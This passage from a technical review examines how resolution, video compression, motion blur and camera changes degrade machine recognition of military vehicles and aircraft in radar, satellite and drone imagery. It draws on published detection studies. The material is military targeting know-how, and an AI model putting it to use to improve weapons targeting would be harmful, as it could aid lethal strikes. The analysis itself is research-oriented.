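Labelled radar images are scarce, so researchers have tried to teach networks what radar images look like in general before training them on labelled vehicles. SARATR-X was pre-trained by filling in hidden patches of about 180,000 unlabelled radar images. It has the same architecture as HiViT, so the difference between the two columns in the first table comes mostly from pre-training.

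SARATR-X did better than HiViT in every row. Its lead was 9.6 points under matched conditions, 18.5 points when the band changed from X to Ku, and 17.5 points on new polarisations. The band and polarisation changes reduced its accuracy by about half as much as HiViT's, or a little more. Changing the depression angle reduced both networks' accuracy by similar amounts. HiViT fell 55 points, from 86.8 percent to an average of 31.4, and SARATR-X fell 57 points, from 96.4 to 39.9. Radar pre-training therefore made the network better overall and less sensitive to band and polarisation, but no less sensitive to angle.

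ConvNeXt, which was pre-trained on photographs, beat SARATR-X at all three new depression angles. Architecture can evidently matter as much as pre-training on radar images. Liu and colleagues wrote that they had found no good method for handling changes of angle or scene.

Pre-training may also have strengthened the network's reliance on the background. In Shaya's tests the two networks were almost equally accurate on complete images, but with the vehicle blanked out SARATR-X was 5.9 points more accurate than ConvNeXt on MSTAR and 4.2 points more accurate on ATRNet-STAR. Shaya guesses that filling in patches of landscape teaches a network a lot about landscape. The evidence covers one pre-trained model and one way of fine-tuning it.

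### FAST-Vehicle

FAST-Vehicle, a smaller Chinese collection of military targets, holds X-band images of nine vehicle types at 0.1-metre resolution, including the T-34-85 tank. In *Bottom-Up Scattering Information Perception Network for SAR target recognition*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained eleven networks on images taken at 26 degrees of depression and tested them at 31, 37 and 45 degrees. Their own network, designed to pick out the parts of a vehicle that reflect most strongly, scored 77.8, 80.0 and 58.8 percent respectively. ResNet, a standard network for photographs, scored 67.2, 70.9 and 55.6 percent.

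A change of only 5 degrees left every network below 80 percent on nine types, a much larger loss than one would expect from MSTAR's 2-degree change. Something besides angle seems to have affected the results, because all eleven networks did better at 37 degrees than at 31. The paper's text dates all the training and test images in these experiments to July 2022, but one of its tables dates the test images to March. If the table is right, both the season and the angle changed between training and testing.

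Zhao and colleagues also kept the angle fixed and changed only the date, training on images from one of the two months and testing on the other. The best network scored 70.2 percent at 31 degrees and 68.9 percent at 45. Vegetation, soil moisture and the exact position of each vehicle can change between the months, so this loss resembles the loss from the scene change in ATRNet-STAR more than the loss from a change of sensor. Two of the nine types made up 54 percent of the test images at 31 degrees, so the overall accuracy at that angle depends heavily on them. Zhao and colleagues gave no scores for networks tested at the same angle and date as their training images, so the losses cannot be divided into mismatch and information loss.

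All three collections come from airborne radars, so none of them shows what happens when a satellite images the same vehicles, typically at several times coarser resolution. Liu and colleagues collected a small amount of satellite data over the same scenes to test this but left it for a later version. They said they had not yet tested the effect of a platform's resolution because of cost.

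## The same images at coarser resolution

Comparing scores across existing image collections is a poor way to measure the effect of resolution. In *One Adapter, Every Resolution* (2026), the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-8B got 46.6 percent right on images with a GSD below 0.5 metres and 51.3 percent on images between 2 and 10 metres. Coarser images are not easier to read, but the two groups came from different sensors and places, which hid the effect of resolution.

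Researchers avoid the problem by blurring and shrinking one set of sharp images to imitate coarser sensors. They then train and test a separate model at each resolution, as Jaffe and colleagues did for each focal length, so a drop in score on the same scenes measures information loss. The labels carry over from the sharp originals, which helps because people struggle to mark cars reliably in an image with 2.4-metre pixels.

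### Satellite images from 30 cm to 4.8 metres

Shermeyer and Van Etten started with 1,415 square kilometres of 30 cm satellite images from 56 places on six continents. They merged the detailed labels into five classes because the original labelling was inconsistent and some types had few examples. They then blurred the images to imitate a smaller telescope and downsampled them to GSDs of 60 cm and 1.2, 2.4 and 4.8 metres.

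They trained the detector YOLT at each resolution and tested it on 338 images. A box counted as correct if its IoU with the true box exceeded 0.25, rather than the usual 0.5. A car seen from above at 30 cm is about six pixels wide, so a box shifted two pixels sideways would fail at 0.5. The table gives average precision by class.

| Class | Mean size | 30 cm | 60 cm | 1.2 m | 2.4 m | 4.8 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
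| Large aircraft | 36.9 m | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.48 |
| Boats | 16.5 m | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Small aircraft | 13.2 m | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.11 | 0.00 |
| Buses and trucks | 8.8 m | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| Small vehicles | 4.7 m | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.19 | 0.03 |
| Mean (mAP) | | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.21 | 0.11 |

The mAP of 0.11 at 4.8 metres comes almost entirely from large aircraft. An air force might still find such a satellite useful for counting transport planes, but not for finding trucks. The small aircraft scores are uncertain by about 0.11 to 0.13 at the three finer resolutions, because the test set held only 178 small aircraft, but the fall from 0.55 to 0.11 is far larger than that. Over the same change in resolution, a small aircraft shrinks from 11 pixels to between five and six.

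Classes of similar size in pixels can lose very different shares of their score. Four of the classes span about seven or eight pixels at some resolution in the table. At that size, small vehicles kept 92 percent of their 30 cm score, large aircraft 69 percent, buses and trucks 58 percent and boats 17 percent. The boat class runs from motorboats to barges, so it includes many objects much smaller than its mean size, and a detector has to distinguish trucks from cars as well as from the road.

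Shermeyer and Van Etten also trained SSD, another detector, on the same images. Its mAP fell from 0.30 at 30 cm to zero at 4.8 metres, where it missed even large aircraft, a class on which YOLT still scored 0.48. The images evidently held information that SSD did not use, so a drop measured with a weak detector can greatly overstate the information loss.

### How sharpening can help without new information

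Super-resolution software predicts a sharper image from a coarse one. It learns from pairs of images, one sharp and one artificially coarsened. Shermeyer and Van Etten tried a 20-layer neural network called VDSR and a simpler program that runs without a graphics processor. No 15 cm satellite images existed for training, so they took programs trained to turn coarser images into 30 cm ones and ran them on the 30 cm images to produce 15 cm ones.

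After retraining on the sharpened images, YOLT rose 13 percent, from 0.53 to 0.60, and SSD rose as much as 36 percent or so, from 0.30 to 0.41. The software cannot recover anything the satellite did not record, so the gains must have another cause, which YOLT's scores with VDSR may help explain.

| Satellite images | Unsharpened | Pixels half the size | Pixels a quarter of the size |
|---|---|---|---|
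| 30 cm | 0.53 | 0.60 | not tested |
| 60 cm | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| 1.2 m | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.39 |

The 60 cm images, once sharpened to 15 cm pixels, gave a higher score than the original 30 cm images. Shermeyer and Van Etten had made the 60 cm images from the 30 cm ones, so the sharpened images cannot contain more information about the test scenes. The detector must therefore have failed to use some of the detail in the 30 cm images. The margin of 0.06 is less than twice its standard error, so chance might account for part of it. But both detectors gained from sharpening 30 cm images, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole effect.

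Networks lose detail because they shrink the image internally. YOLT reduces it 16-fold, so a car 16 pixels long occupies about one cell of the final grid, although a side path preserves some finer detail. Doubling the size of the image makes the car span about two cells. Poster, Hu and Nasrabadi (2023) warn in *Long-Range Thermal Target Detection in Data-Limited Settings Using Restricted Receptive Fields* that early shrinking can destroy the little signal a distant vehicle provides. They improved detection with a network that shrinks its input less.

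SSD's scores also fit this explanation. When VDSR sharpened the images from 30 to 15 cm, SSD's score rose from 0.48 to 0.72 on small vehicles but fell from 0.70 to 0.53 on large aircraft. The aircraft already had enough pixels, and halving the pixel size meant the network's input covered only half the width of ground.

Plain enlargement might do nearly as well as the sharpening program. In *Satellite Imagery Multiscale Rapid Detection with Windowed Networks* (2018), Van Etten had already enlarged parts of an image to simulate higher resolution without adding information. In *Delineate Anything Flow* (2025), researchers outlining farm fields enlarged 10-metre satellite images to 2.5-metre pixels by simple interpolation, and the results approached those from a real 3-metre satellite. Shermeyer and Van Etten did not train a detector on plainly enlarged images, which would have shown whether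 the sharpening program itself contributed anything, for example by adding learned detail about how car edges usually look.

Sharpening the images is an easy remedy, and it worked at 30 and 60 cm. At 1.2 metres and coarser, it changed YOLT's mAP by between −0.02 and +0.04, because enlarging the images gave the detector no more information to use. Sharpening also adds a risk when identifying similar vehicles, since a program that fills in likely details could draw the fittings of a T-72 onto a T-62. Poster and colleagues doubt that much detail can be recovered from a thermal target 15 pixels in size.

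### The coarsest image that still distinguishes aircraft types

Ciolino and Maddox (2024), in *From Pixels to Planes*, asked how light a camera on a high-altitude platform could be. They collected 8,123 images from Google, Bing and Mapbox, showing 46,459 civilian, military and museum aircraft of 120 types. They made six coarser sets, down to 2.4 metres, from images at a nominal resolution of 0.3 metres, and trained the detector YOLOv8s on each. A detection counted as correct only if it got both the aircraft's type and its location right.

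Ciolino and Maddox concluded that most aircraft need a GSD of 0.86 metres or finer. Scores for types with wingspans under 20 metres fell sharply at 1.2 metres, while scores for large aircraft fell little. Most of the additional errors at coarse resolution were misidentified types and missed aircraft. The threshold is approximate, because 0.86 and 1.2 metres were neighbouring steps in the test and the decline could begin anywhere between them. They also set no minimum score for "accurate".

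Nearest-neighbour shrinking makes the figure harder to apply to a real camera. At 2.4 metres it keeps one pixel in 64 and discards the rest, so a thin wingtip survives or vanishes depending on where the kept pixels fall. A real sensor gathers light from the whole patch of ground under each pixel, and its lens blurs neighbouring patches together. Jagged edges make the simulated images worse than real ones, but the lack of blur keeps their contrast high, so the true threshold could be above or below 0.86 metres.

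The nominal resolution is also doubtful. Web maps normally enlarge the ground more the farther it is from the equator, so the zoom level that Ciolino and Maddox used gives 0.3 metres per pixel at the equator but about 0.23 at 40 degrees north. They mention no correction for this. If they made none, an airfield image at that latitude labelled 0.86 metres had a GSD of about 0.66 metres.

### Models tested at a resolution they never trained on

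A unit that receives a coarser camera will often keep using its old model for a while, and experiments that retrain the model at every resolution don't cover that case. *You Only Look Twice* (Van Etten, 2018) tested detection both with and without retraining on the same cars. Van Etten made 12 coarser versions of 15 cm aerial photographs, down to 3 metres, and tested on 19,807 cars in Utah, a region he had kept out of training.

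Van Etten trained a single model at 30 cm, and its F1 was 0.9 at that resolution but fell rapidly on coarser images. Models he trained separately at each resolution declined much more slowly, from 0.92 at 15 cm to 0.87 at 60 cm and 0.27 at 3 metres. Since retraining recovered nearly all of the 30 cm model's loss at 60 cm, almost all of that loss came from the mismatch between training and test resolution. Van Etten gave the 30 cm model's other scores only as a curve, but by 3 metres information loss must account for most of the drop, since even the model retrained at that resolution scored only 0.27.

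The 30 cm model also did slightly worse on the sharper 15 cm images. *Do Satellite Tasks Need Special Pretraining?* (2025) points out that this is easy to fix by shrinking the sharper images to the old resolution. Doing so preserves the old performance but gives up whatever the better camera could have added. Tests in *PANGAEA* (2024) suggest that this loss can be large. Prithvi, a network pre-trained on 30-metre satellite images, mapped land cover with a mean IoU of 46.8 percent from 2-metre images, but only 31.0 percent after researchers shrank them to match its pre-training. Mapping land cover is a different task from finding vehicles, but small objects would presumably suffer at least as much.

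Most recent studies have tested only some of the combinations of training and test resolution needed to separate mismatch from information loss. *GEO-Bench-2* (2025) trained networks on sharp images, blurred only the validation and test images, and found that scores tended to fall for every network. *Cross-Resolution SAR Target Detection Using Structural Hierarchy Adaptation and Reliable Adjacency Alignment* (2025) describes losses for radar both from fine to coarse resolution and from coarse to fine. In radar, shrinking a sharper image does not reproduce a coarser radar's speckle.

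Training on mixed resolutions looks promising. Baudchon, Ouaknine and colleagues (2025), in *SelvaBox*, trained one tree-crown detector on four datasets at resolutions from 3 to 10 cm, and it ranked first or second on every dataset they tested. Resolution may well be the easiest mismatch to fix, because an army that knows the GSD of its next camera can blur and shrink its existing labelled images and retrain before the camera arrives.

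### Pixels on target and the Johnson criteria

Shermeyer and Van Etten reported that detection improves markedly once objects exceed about 20 pixels, while Van Etten reported that cars of 5 pixels are enough for an F1 above 0.85. The figures differ partly because Van Etten's detector detected only cars, while Shermeyer and Van Etten's had to distinguish five classes. Van Etten also measured pixels along a 3-metre box drawn around each car's centre, so a car 4.5 metres long spans 7.5 pixels at his 5-pixel limit.

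At 60 cm resolution, a car 1.8 metres wide spans three pixels, or 1.5 of Johnson's cycles, and his formula gives a human observer an 82 percent chance of detecting it. Van Etten's retrained model scored an F1 of 0.87. At 1.2 metres, Johnson's formula gives 28 percent, while Van Etten's fitted line gives an F1 of about 0.72. F1 and detection probability are different measures, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that the network used more than the car's own pixels, perhaps including the rows in which cars stand along streets and in car parks. A tank at the edge of a wood lacks such context, so Van Etten's 5 pixels may be too few to detect it.

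The two approaches roughly agree on the resolution needed to name the type. An aircraft with a wingspan of 10 to 20 metres covers 12 to 23 pixels at 0.86 metres per pixel, or about 6 to 12 cycles. Johnson's observers needed 6.4 cycles to identify a vehicle model half the time.

People also need finer resolution to find targets in clutter. In *Comparing Human Performance on Target Localization* (2024), 11 people searched for towers among buildings, trees and clouds, and needed 5.5 cycles in near infrared and 6.7 in long-wave infrared to find half of them. These figures are well above Johnson's single cycle for detection, though the two measures are not exactly equivalent because the study used a newer US Army model that also accounts for contrast.

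A pixel threshold should refer to the image that the network receives. *GeoScope* (2026) gives the example of a car that spans 15 pixels in a satellite scene 10,000 pixels wide. If a model shrinks the whole scene to 2.5 million pixels, the car spans only about two. To detect people at sea, *Maritime Small Object Detection from UAVs using Deep Learning* (2025) chose the image size according to the drone's altitude, so that a person would still cover at least 80 pixels (about 4 by 21), a minimum taken from earlier work.

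Thresholds also come out too low when test images resemble the training images. Poster and colleagues describe an experiment on thermal video of military vehicles in which three networks exceeded 96 percent mAP even at the longest ranges, because the training and test frames came from the same video sequences.

### What simulated coarsening leaves out

Shrinking an image from 30 cm to 4.8 metres per pixel averages 256 pixels into one, which reduces random noise about 16-fold. A real satellite with a small telescope collects less light and adds noise of its own. The simulated images also keep the original camera's colour response and processing, and the atmospheric conditions on the day the picture was taken. A model would probably score lower on real coarse images, even if it were trained on them, and the labels would be worse if people had to draw them without a sharp version to refer to.

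Part of the loss may also come from having less training data, rather than from the coarser resolution itself. According to *Segmentation of arbitrary features in very high resolution remote sensing imagery* (2024), the most realistic way of simulating a higher-flying camera leaves fewer image tiles to train on. In Shermeyer and Van Etten's study, an input of 544 by 544 pixels covered 164 metres of ground at 30 cm and would cover 2.6 kilometres at 4.8 metres, so the same land would yield 1/256 as many separate tiles.

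*Towards Large Scale Geostatistical Methane Monitoring with Part-based Object Detection* (2025) provides a direct check against a real sensor. Researchers trained a detector for objects such as storage tanks on aerial images at 0.5 and 1.5 metres, and on SPOT satellite images at 1.5 metres. The satellite scores were close behind the aerial scores at 1.5 metres, and both were well below the score at 0.5 metres, so most of the loss in moving to the satellite came with the coarser pixels. The remaining gap may not be due to the sensor, because the researchers transferred the labels from the aerial images, and some structures had appeared or disappeared between the two dates.

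## The same images after compression and motion blur

The coarsened images in the last section were degraded only by their larger pixels. Video from a small drone also loses detail before it reaches a model, because the camera's movement blurs the picture during each exposure and an encoder discards detail to fit the video through a radio link. Neither changes the number of pixels on target, so a GSD calculation doesn't account for them.

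### How video compression discards detail

*Towards Live Video Analytics with On-Drone Deeper-yet-Compatible Compression* (Guo and Peng, 2021) describes the steps shared by common video formats, including H.264 and its successor H.265. In the first step, prediction, the encoder stores an occasional complete picture, called an I-frame, and between these it stores P-frames, which hold only the changes from earlier frames. To make a P-frame, it divides the picture into blocks, often 16 pixels square, looks for the patch in an earlier frame most similar to each block, and records how far the patch has moved and what difference remains.

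The encoder then converts each block of differences into coefficients, one for the block's average and the rest for coarser and finer patterns of light and dark. Almost all the loss comes from the next step, quantisation, in which the encoder divides every coefficient by some number and rounds the result. If three coefficients are 120, 12 and 5, dividing by 4 gives 30, 3 and 1, from which the receiver recovers 120, 12 and 4. Dividing by 40 gives 3, 0 and 0, and the receiver cannot recover the two weaker patterns.

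A lorry that fills several blocks and stands out from the road produces large coefficients, which survive coarse rounding. A dusty car 10 pixels long on a dirt track changes part of one block by a few brightness levels, so its coefficients may all round to zero. If the car is moving, the encoder may reuse the old block and ignore the difference, and the decoded video then shows the car where it was a moment ago or not at all. Guo and Peng raised the threshold below which their encoder ignores such differences, because this saved bits and most of the differences came from imperfect motion data.

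A moving camera also uses extra bits because every block in the picture shifts. In a test on 220 frames, Guo and Peng used a drone's speed and position to cancel this shared shift, which shrank the P-frames by 32 percent on average. A fixed security camera doesn't need these extra bits, so a bitrate that works for it may be too low for a drone.

### What the radio link can carry

*Hybrid Visual Telemetry for Bandwidth-Constrained Robotic Vision* (Trukhina and Vashkelis, 2026) sets its low-bitrate test at 0.8 megabits per second (Mbps) for drone video of 1280 by 720 pixels at 15 frames a second. Uncompressed, that video would need about 330 Mbps, so the encoder has to shrink it about 400-fold. *UAV-Based Human Body Detector Selection and Fusion for Geolocated Saliency Map Generation* (Rudol, Doherty and colleagues, 2024) tests rates from 0.05 to 20 Mbps. Researchers chose these rates for their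 experiments and did not measure them on military links. However, the Range Commanders Council's guide for US test ranges covers H.264, so experiments with civilian video formats are also relevant to military video.

A fixed-capacity link also makes image quality depend on the scene. The encoder can quantise finely over an empty field, but it has to quantise more coarsely over a town to stay within the same 0.8 Mbps. A model could therefore do worse over the town even with the same vehicles, height and camera.

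Lost data cause a different kind of failure. Each P-frame depends on earlier frames, so one lost packet can corrupt every picture until the next I-frame, and some receivers freeze the last good picture. If I-frames come every two seconds, a car travelling at 15 metres a second could be 30 metres from where the software marks it. Guo and Peng note that drone connections fail more often at higher altitudes. Training cannot recover a frame that never arrived, so this is information loss, but a tracker can bridge a short gap by extrapolating the car's path. The compression tests below used stored video files, so they do not cover packet loss.

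### Detectors on compressed video

O'Byrne, Sugrue and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Video Compression on the Performance of Object Detection Systems*, compressed 50 surveillance videos with H.264 at five quality levels, set by the constant rate factor (CRF). This encoder setting holds quality roughly steady and lets the bitrate vary, and a higher CRF means coarser quantisation. They ran the detector YOLOv5 on 5,790 labelled frames showing people, bikes and vehicles.

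| CRF | Average bitrate (Mbps) | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 22 | 2.32 | 0.89 |
| 32 | 0.63 | 0.90 |
| 37 | 0.34 | 0.89 |
| 42 | 0.19 | 0.84 |
| 47 | 0.12 | 0.76 |

The bitrate fell almost sevenfold between CRF 22 and 37 with hardly any effect on F1. Above 37, F1 dropped, and at CRF 47 detection still worked well on some of the 50 videos but failed badly on others. The failures were concentrated in dark or unevenly lit scenes and among fast-moving objects. Detection of bikes declined most, probably because their thin frames produce weak coefficients. As compression increased, the detector also lost people who appeared small sooner than those who appeared large. At CRF 22, 90 percent of the people it missed had boxes with diagonals under 112 pixels in the network's 544-pixel input. At CRF 47, 90 percent had diagonals under 166 pixels.

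Most of the F1 loss at CRF 47 probably comes from information that compression destroyed. Compression had lowered F1 by 13 points, and when O'Byrne and colleagues retrained the detector with 22,571 extra images that imitated compression damage, F1 rose by only about 1 percent. Coarse quantisation also deletes weak patterns outright, and people in one night-time street scene became hard even for a human viewer to make out. However, the extra images added only about a tenth to a training set of 229,489, and they came from still photographs that the researchers had warped to imitate motion. A model trained mostly on heavily compressed video might recover more, and O'Byrne and colleagues cite earlier work by Poyser and colleagues in which retraining on compressed images helped.

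Rudol and colleagues took 69 minutes of drone video of people at four sites, reduced it to 1024 by 576 pixels at 30 frames a second, and compressed it with H.264, H.265 and VP9. Ten configurations of existing detection networks lost almost no performance down to 2.5 Mbps, and in some cases down to 1 Mbps. Below that, performance fell fastest with H.264, more slowly with VP9 and slowest with H.265, which was still usable at 0.5 Mbps. The researchers chose the fastest encoder settings to keep delay low, and slower settings would have given better pictures at the same bitrates.

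In this test, 1 Mbps is about 0.06 bits per pixel, the same as Trukhina and Vashkelis used at 0.8 Mbps. Their setting is therefore close to the point where detectors start to fail, and switching from H.265 to H.264 at that rate could reduce accuracy even with the same camera.

Two of the smaller networks scored poorly at nearly every bitrate, but their scores barely changed as the bitrate fell. They shrink each frame to 300 by 300 pixels, which discards much of the detail that compression would have removed. Their scores stayed flat because they never used that detail, so the flat curve is not evidence of robustness.

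Detection accuracy falls far more for very small objects. Qi, Ding and colleagues (2026) compressed drone photographs from VisDrone with AVIF, a still-image format, in *Spend the Bits Where the Tiny Objects Are*. At about 0.2 bits per pixel, average precision for objects smaller than 16 by 16 pixels fell from 8.7 to 4.6 percent. This bit rate is higher than in the video tests because a still image cannot reuse data from earlier frames. The detector was not retrained, so part of the drop could come from the mismatch between its training images and the compressed ones. But compression can also remove much of the information about an object that small, because few coefficients encode it.

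### Sending part of the picture, or only the answer

If most of the frame is empty ground, a drone can save bits by compressing only that ground heavily. Guo and Peng used coarse quantisation everywhere except on roads, around moving objects and around vehicles that the detector had already found. Together with the motion correction and lower resolution for nearby ground, this cut the data 9.5-fold on average across 100 minutes of drone video. F1 mostly fell by less than 1.5 percent. The method relies on vehicles being on roads, which suits traffic monitoring, but it would coarsely quantise a tank parked at the edge of a wood.

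Qi and colleagues had a detector on the drone propose regions, and sent a region only if the expected number of correct detections in it was high enough for its size in bytes. To reach the same average precision on tiny objects, this method needed 42 percent fewer bits than sending every region above a tuned confidence threshold. On objects of all sizes, it needed 25 percent more, because large regions take more bytes and the method dropped them first.

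Such schemes make the receiver dependent on the detector aboard the drone. At a common threshold of 0.25, Qi and colleagues found that 41.5 percent of all tiny objects lay in regions that the drone never sent, even though the detector had been trained on the same kind of images. After a change of camera, a mismatched detector would leave out more regions, and analysts on the ground could not notice the mistake because they would never receive those parts of the image.

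Trukhina and Vashkelis kept the whole video at low quality and added sharp still crops of selected objects. In a pilot on 60 frames from a single sequence, a fairly selective version added 3.1 percent to the data and raised the classifier's average confidence. A stricter version added 1.5 percent, and average confidence fell slightly. The pilot did not measure accuracy, which can differ widely from confidence, as Simpson's missile program showed.

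Engineers have also started to design video formats for software instead of viewers. According to *Recent Advances of End-to-End Video Coding Technologies for AVS Standard Development* (2026), the standards body MPEG began work on video coding for machines in July 2019. *Symmetric Entropy-Constrained Video Coding for Machines* (2025) describes one branch, which adapts ordinary video, for example by lowering the resolution or bit depth and favouring regions of interest. The other branch sends the numbers that a network computes partway through its analysis. *Machines Serve Human* (2025) notes that this often saves more bits, but people cannot recover the image's details from those numbers. This is a serious drawback for military users, because an analyst would have nothing to check the software's answer against.

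*CI-ICM* (2026) reports that its machine-oriented image format maintained detection accuracy at much lower bitrates than general formats did. The tests used one detector, Faster R-CNN. A format tuned to one network may work less well with another, so replacing the recogniser could create a new mismatch.

Running the model on the drone avoids compression. Rudol and colleagues argue that processing elsewhere makes sense only if it is faster even after counting the time to encode, send and decode the video, or if the drone cannot run the model at all. In 2021 Guo and Peng found that ordinary drones could not run even a very small detector at one frame a second. Better small computers have since gone into attack drones, but where they have to shrink each frame, the images lose resolution instead of being degraded by compression. An onboard model also receives clean frames, so training it on archived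 datalink video creates the opposite mismatch. The flat scores between CRF 22 and 37 suggest that this matters little unless the archive is heavily compressed.

### How movement smears an image

A camera that turns while its shutter is open spreads each point of the scene along a line:

Smear in pixels = rotation rate × exposure time / angle of one pixel

Each pixel covers an angle equal to the pixel pitch divided by the focal length. For the earlier camera, with 3.45-micrometre pixels and a 50 mm lens, this is 69 microradians. If the camera turns at 0.1 radians per second (about 6 degrees per second) during a 5-millisecond exposure, the image smears by about 7 pixels.

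At 1,000 metres the 7-pixel smear covers half a metre on the ground, and the 4.5-metre car spans 65 pixels. At 3,000 metres the smear is still 7 pixels, but the car spans only 22, so the smear is a third as long as the car. The 150 mm lens that brought the car back to 65 pixels would not help, because each pixel then covers a third of the angle and the smear grows to about 22 pixels. By contrast, the drone's forward movement at 20 metres a second smears the ground by 10 centimetres in 5 milliseconds, whatever the height.

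A 7-pixel smear turns any pattern that repeats every 7 pixels in the direction of the smear into uniform grey, and finer patterns keep at most about a fifth of their contrast. From the side at 1,000 metres, the car is 22 pixels high, so a vertical smear leaves about three usable cycles across its height, fewer than Johnson's observers needed to tell a tank from a truck. A vertical smear doesn't blur detail along the car's length, so the damage depends on the direction of the smear as well as its size.

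Blur from vibration stops growing once the exposure is long enough for the camera to swing from one side to the other, because the camera then moves back over the same path. If the mount shakes the camera by 0.1 milliradians to either side 100 times a second, that swing takes 5 milliseconds and smears the image by about 3 pixels. Turns, gusts and vibration usually occur together, and *DREB-Net* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) attributes the complicated blur in drone images to this mix of movements.

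A gimbal is a motorised mount that turns the camera against the aircraft's rotation. If it cancelled 95 percent of the rotation in the example, the smear would shrink from 7 pixels to about a third of a pixel. It cannot cancel the aircraft's forward movement or the target's movement, and its motors may be too slow to follow fast vibration. A model moved from a reconnaissance drone with a gimbal to a small attack drone with a fixed camera can therefore receive blurrier images, even if both drones carry the same camera.

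At night the sensor needs a longer exposure to collect enough light. At 30 frames a second the longest possible exposure is about 33 milliseconds, and rotation at 0.1 radians per second then smears the image by 48 pixels, or 2.4 with the gimbal. The operator can instead keep the exposure short and amplify the signal, but this also amplifies the noise. Random noise differs in every frame, so the encoder cannot predict it and spends bits on it, leaving fewer for the vehicle. This may partly explain why dark scenes did so badly in the compression tests.

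### Rolling shutter

Many cheap cameras read the sensor row by row, so they record the bottom of the picture slightly later than the top. *Mini-Unmanned Aerial Vehicle-Based Remote Sensing* (2018) reports that images twist and slant when such a camera moves. *Geometric Models of Rolling-Shutter Cameras* describes the same distortion in moving objects.

The effect on a single vehicle is usually small. Suppose the camera reads 2,000 rows in 20 milliseconds while turning sideways at 0.1 radians per second. The top and bottom of the frame are then offset by 29 pixels, but a car that spans 65 rows slants by only about one pixel. The full offset matters more to software that computes the car's position on a map or lines up successive frames. The distortion moves pixels but removes few of them, and software given the camera's motion can move them back, so any loss in recognition should come mainly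 from mismatch with the training images.

### Detectors on blurred images

Two earlier studies cited by O'Byrne and colleagues found that image classifiers tolerate all but the most severe JPEG compression but are more sensitive to blur and noise. Sayed and Brostow (2020), in *Improved Handling of Motion Blur in Online Object Detection*, tested how much of the accuracy lost to blur can be recovered through training. They blurred everyday photographs with simulated camera movements that were shaky, back-and-forth or nearly straight, then trained the detector Faster R-CNN on a mixture of images, 90 percent of them blurred.

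They then tested on three other collections. RealBlur was shot with pairs of cameras with linked shutters, so its blur is real, while the blur in GOPRO and REDS is made from high-speed video. None of the three has hand-drawn boxes, so the researchers used a stronger detector's output on the sharp versions as ground truth. The table gives mAP in percent at an overlap threshold of 0.5.

| Images | Detector | GOPRO | RealBlur | REDS |
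|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp | Trained on sharp images | 35.9 | 42.4 | 42.0 |
| Blurred | Trained on sharp images | 19.6 | 29.0 | 24.4 |
| Blurred | Trained on mixed blur | 26.5 | 35.6 | 29.2 |
| Blurred | Separate networks for long and short exposures | 28.2 | 36.4 | 32.6 |
| Blurred, then deblurred | Trained on sharp images | 2.2 | 28.8 | 31.8 |

On RealBlur, the detector trained on sharp images lost 13.4 points to blur, and the best system trained on blurred images recovered 7.4 of them. It also recovered about half the loss on the other two collections. Motion blur does destroy information, as optics predicts, but roughly half the loss in these tests came from the mismatch between sharp training images and blurred test images. The share due to mismatch is probably somewhat higher, because the system trained on simulated blur and might have done better with real examples. However, the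 photographs showed everyday scenes, and a distant vehicle seen from the air has less detail, so training on blurred images may recover less of the loss.

The network trained on mixed blur scored between 1.5 and 5 points lower on sharp images than the original. Sayed and Brostow largely avoided this drop by adding a small network that estimated the type of blur and passed the image to a suitable detector. Their best version also varied the pixel values of some training images.

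Deblurring the images first recovered more than two fifths of the loss on REDS but nothing on RealBlur, and it was about 12 times slower. Its score of 2.2 on GOPRO is hard to believe, because the same method scored 26.7 when Sayed and Brostow repeated the test with boxes enlarged to cover the whole smear. Scores for methods without deblurring changed far less. Even leaving GOPRO aside, training on blurred images was more reliable than deblurring.

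Some of the measured loss also came from the labels. A car that moves during the exposure has no single correct position, and if the simulated smear extends to one side, the original box no longer fits the blurred car. Training with these misplaced boxes lowered scores by up to 8 to 10 points under the most severe blur. Centring the smear on the box removed this error, and enlarging the boxes improved most results further.

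As a compromise, Li and colleagues trained a network for drone images to restore the sharp image as well as detect objects, then removed most of the restoration part before use. On VisDrone images with simulated blur, adding this part raised mAP from 0.283 to 0.304, and further changes to the network raised it to 0.344. The best of 11 existing detectors, all retrained on the same blurred images, reached 0.291. Average precision for people, the smallest class, rose from 0.118 to 0.213. A plain detector retrained on blurred images therefore misses usable detail, so its score overstates the information loss. Li and colleagues gave no score for sharp images, so the remaining loss is unknown.

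Deblurring software can recover more detail from video than from a single photograph. If a vibrating camera smears one frame badly and the next only slightly, the second frame holds real detail that the first has lost. *UAV Video Deblurring via Motion-Aware Diffusion* (2026) restored blurred VisDrone video before detection and reported better results than with an earlier deblurring method. Diffusion models generate plausible detail, though, so they carry the same risk as sharpening software when vehicles look alike. For a drone with a small computer, retraining the detector on simulated blur is easier, since it adds no processing time in flight.

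## Models moved to a different camera or image collection

A replacement camera changes colour, noise, sharpness and contrast together, even if it flies on the same aircraft at the same height and puts the same number of pixels on the target. Software that blurs or compresses an image changes only one property.

### Differences between cameras of the same modality

Spectral response is the sensitivity of each colour channel to each wavelength of light. If a new camera shifts every colour consistently, a correction table can undo the shift, and any loss in accuracy comes from the mismatch with the training images. But each channel adds up light over a range of wavelengths, so two different paints can give identical values on one camera and different values on another. A camouflage net that stands out from grass on the old camera may match it on the new one, and no training can recover a colour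 difference that the new camera doesn't record.

Noise depends on how much light each pixel collects. A pixel that collects 10,000 photons has a random error of about 1 percent, and one that collects 100 has an error of about 10 percent. With the same lens, pixels half as wide collect a quarter of the light, so a new chip with smaller pixels can put more of them on a truck but make each one noisier. Lenses also differ in how much they blur edges. Many cameras sharpen the picture to hide the blur, which leaves a thin light or dark rim along edges. These rims cover much of a car that is 10 pixels long, and a network can learn them as part of the car's appearance.

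Many satellites carry a sharp single-band camera and a colour camera with pixels about four times as wide. Pan-sharpening software merges their images into one sharp colour image. On WorldView-3, a car 4.5 metres long spans about 15 pixels in the sharp band but fewer than four in the colour bands, so the software has to estimate much of the car's colour. Another supplier's software may estimate it differently from the same data.

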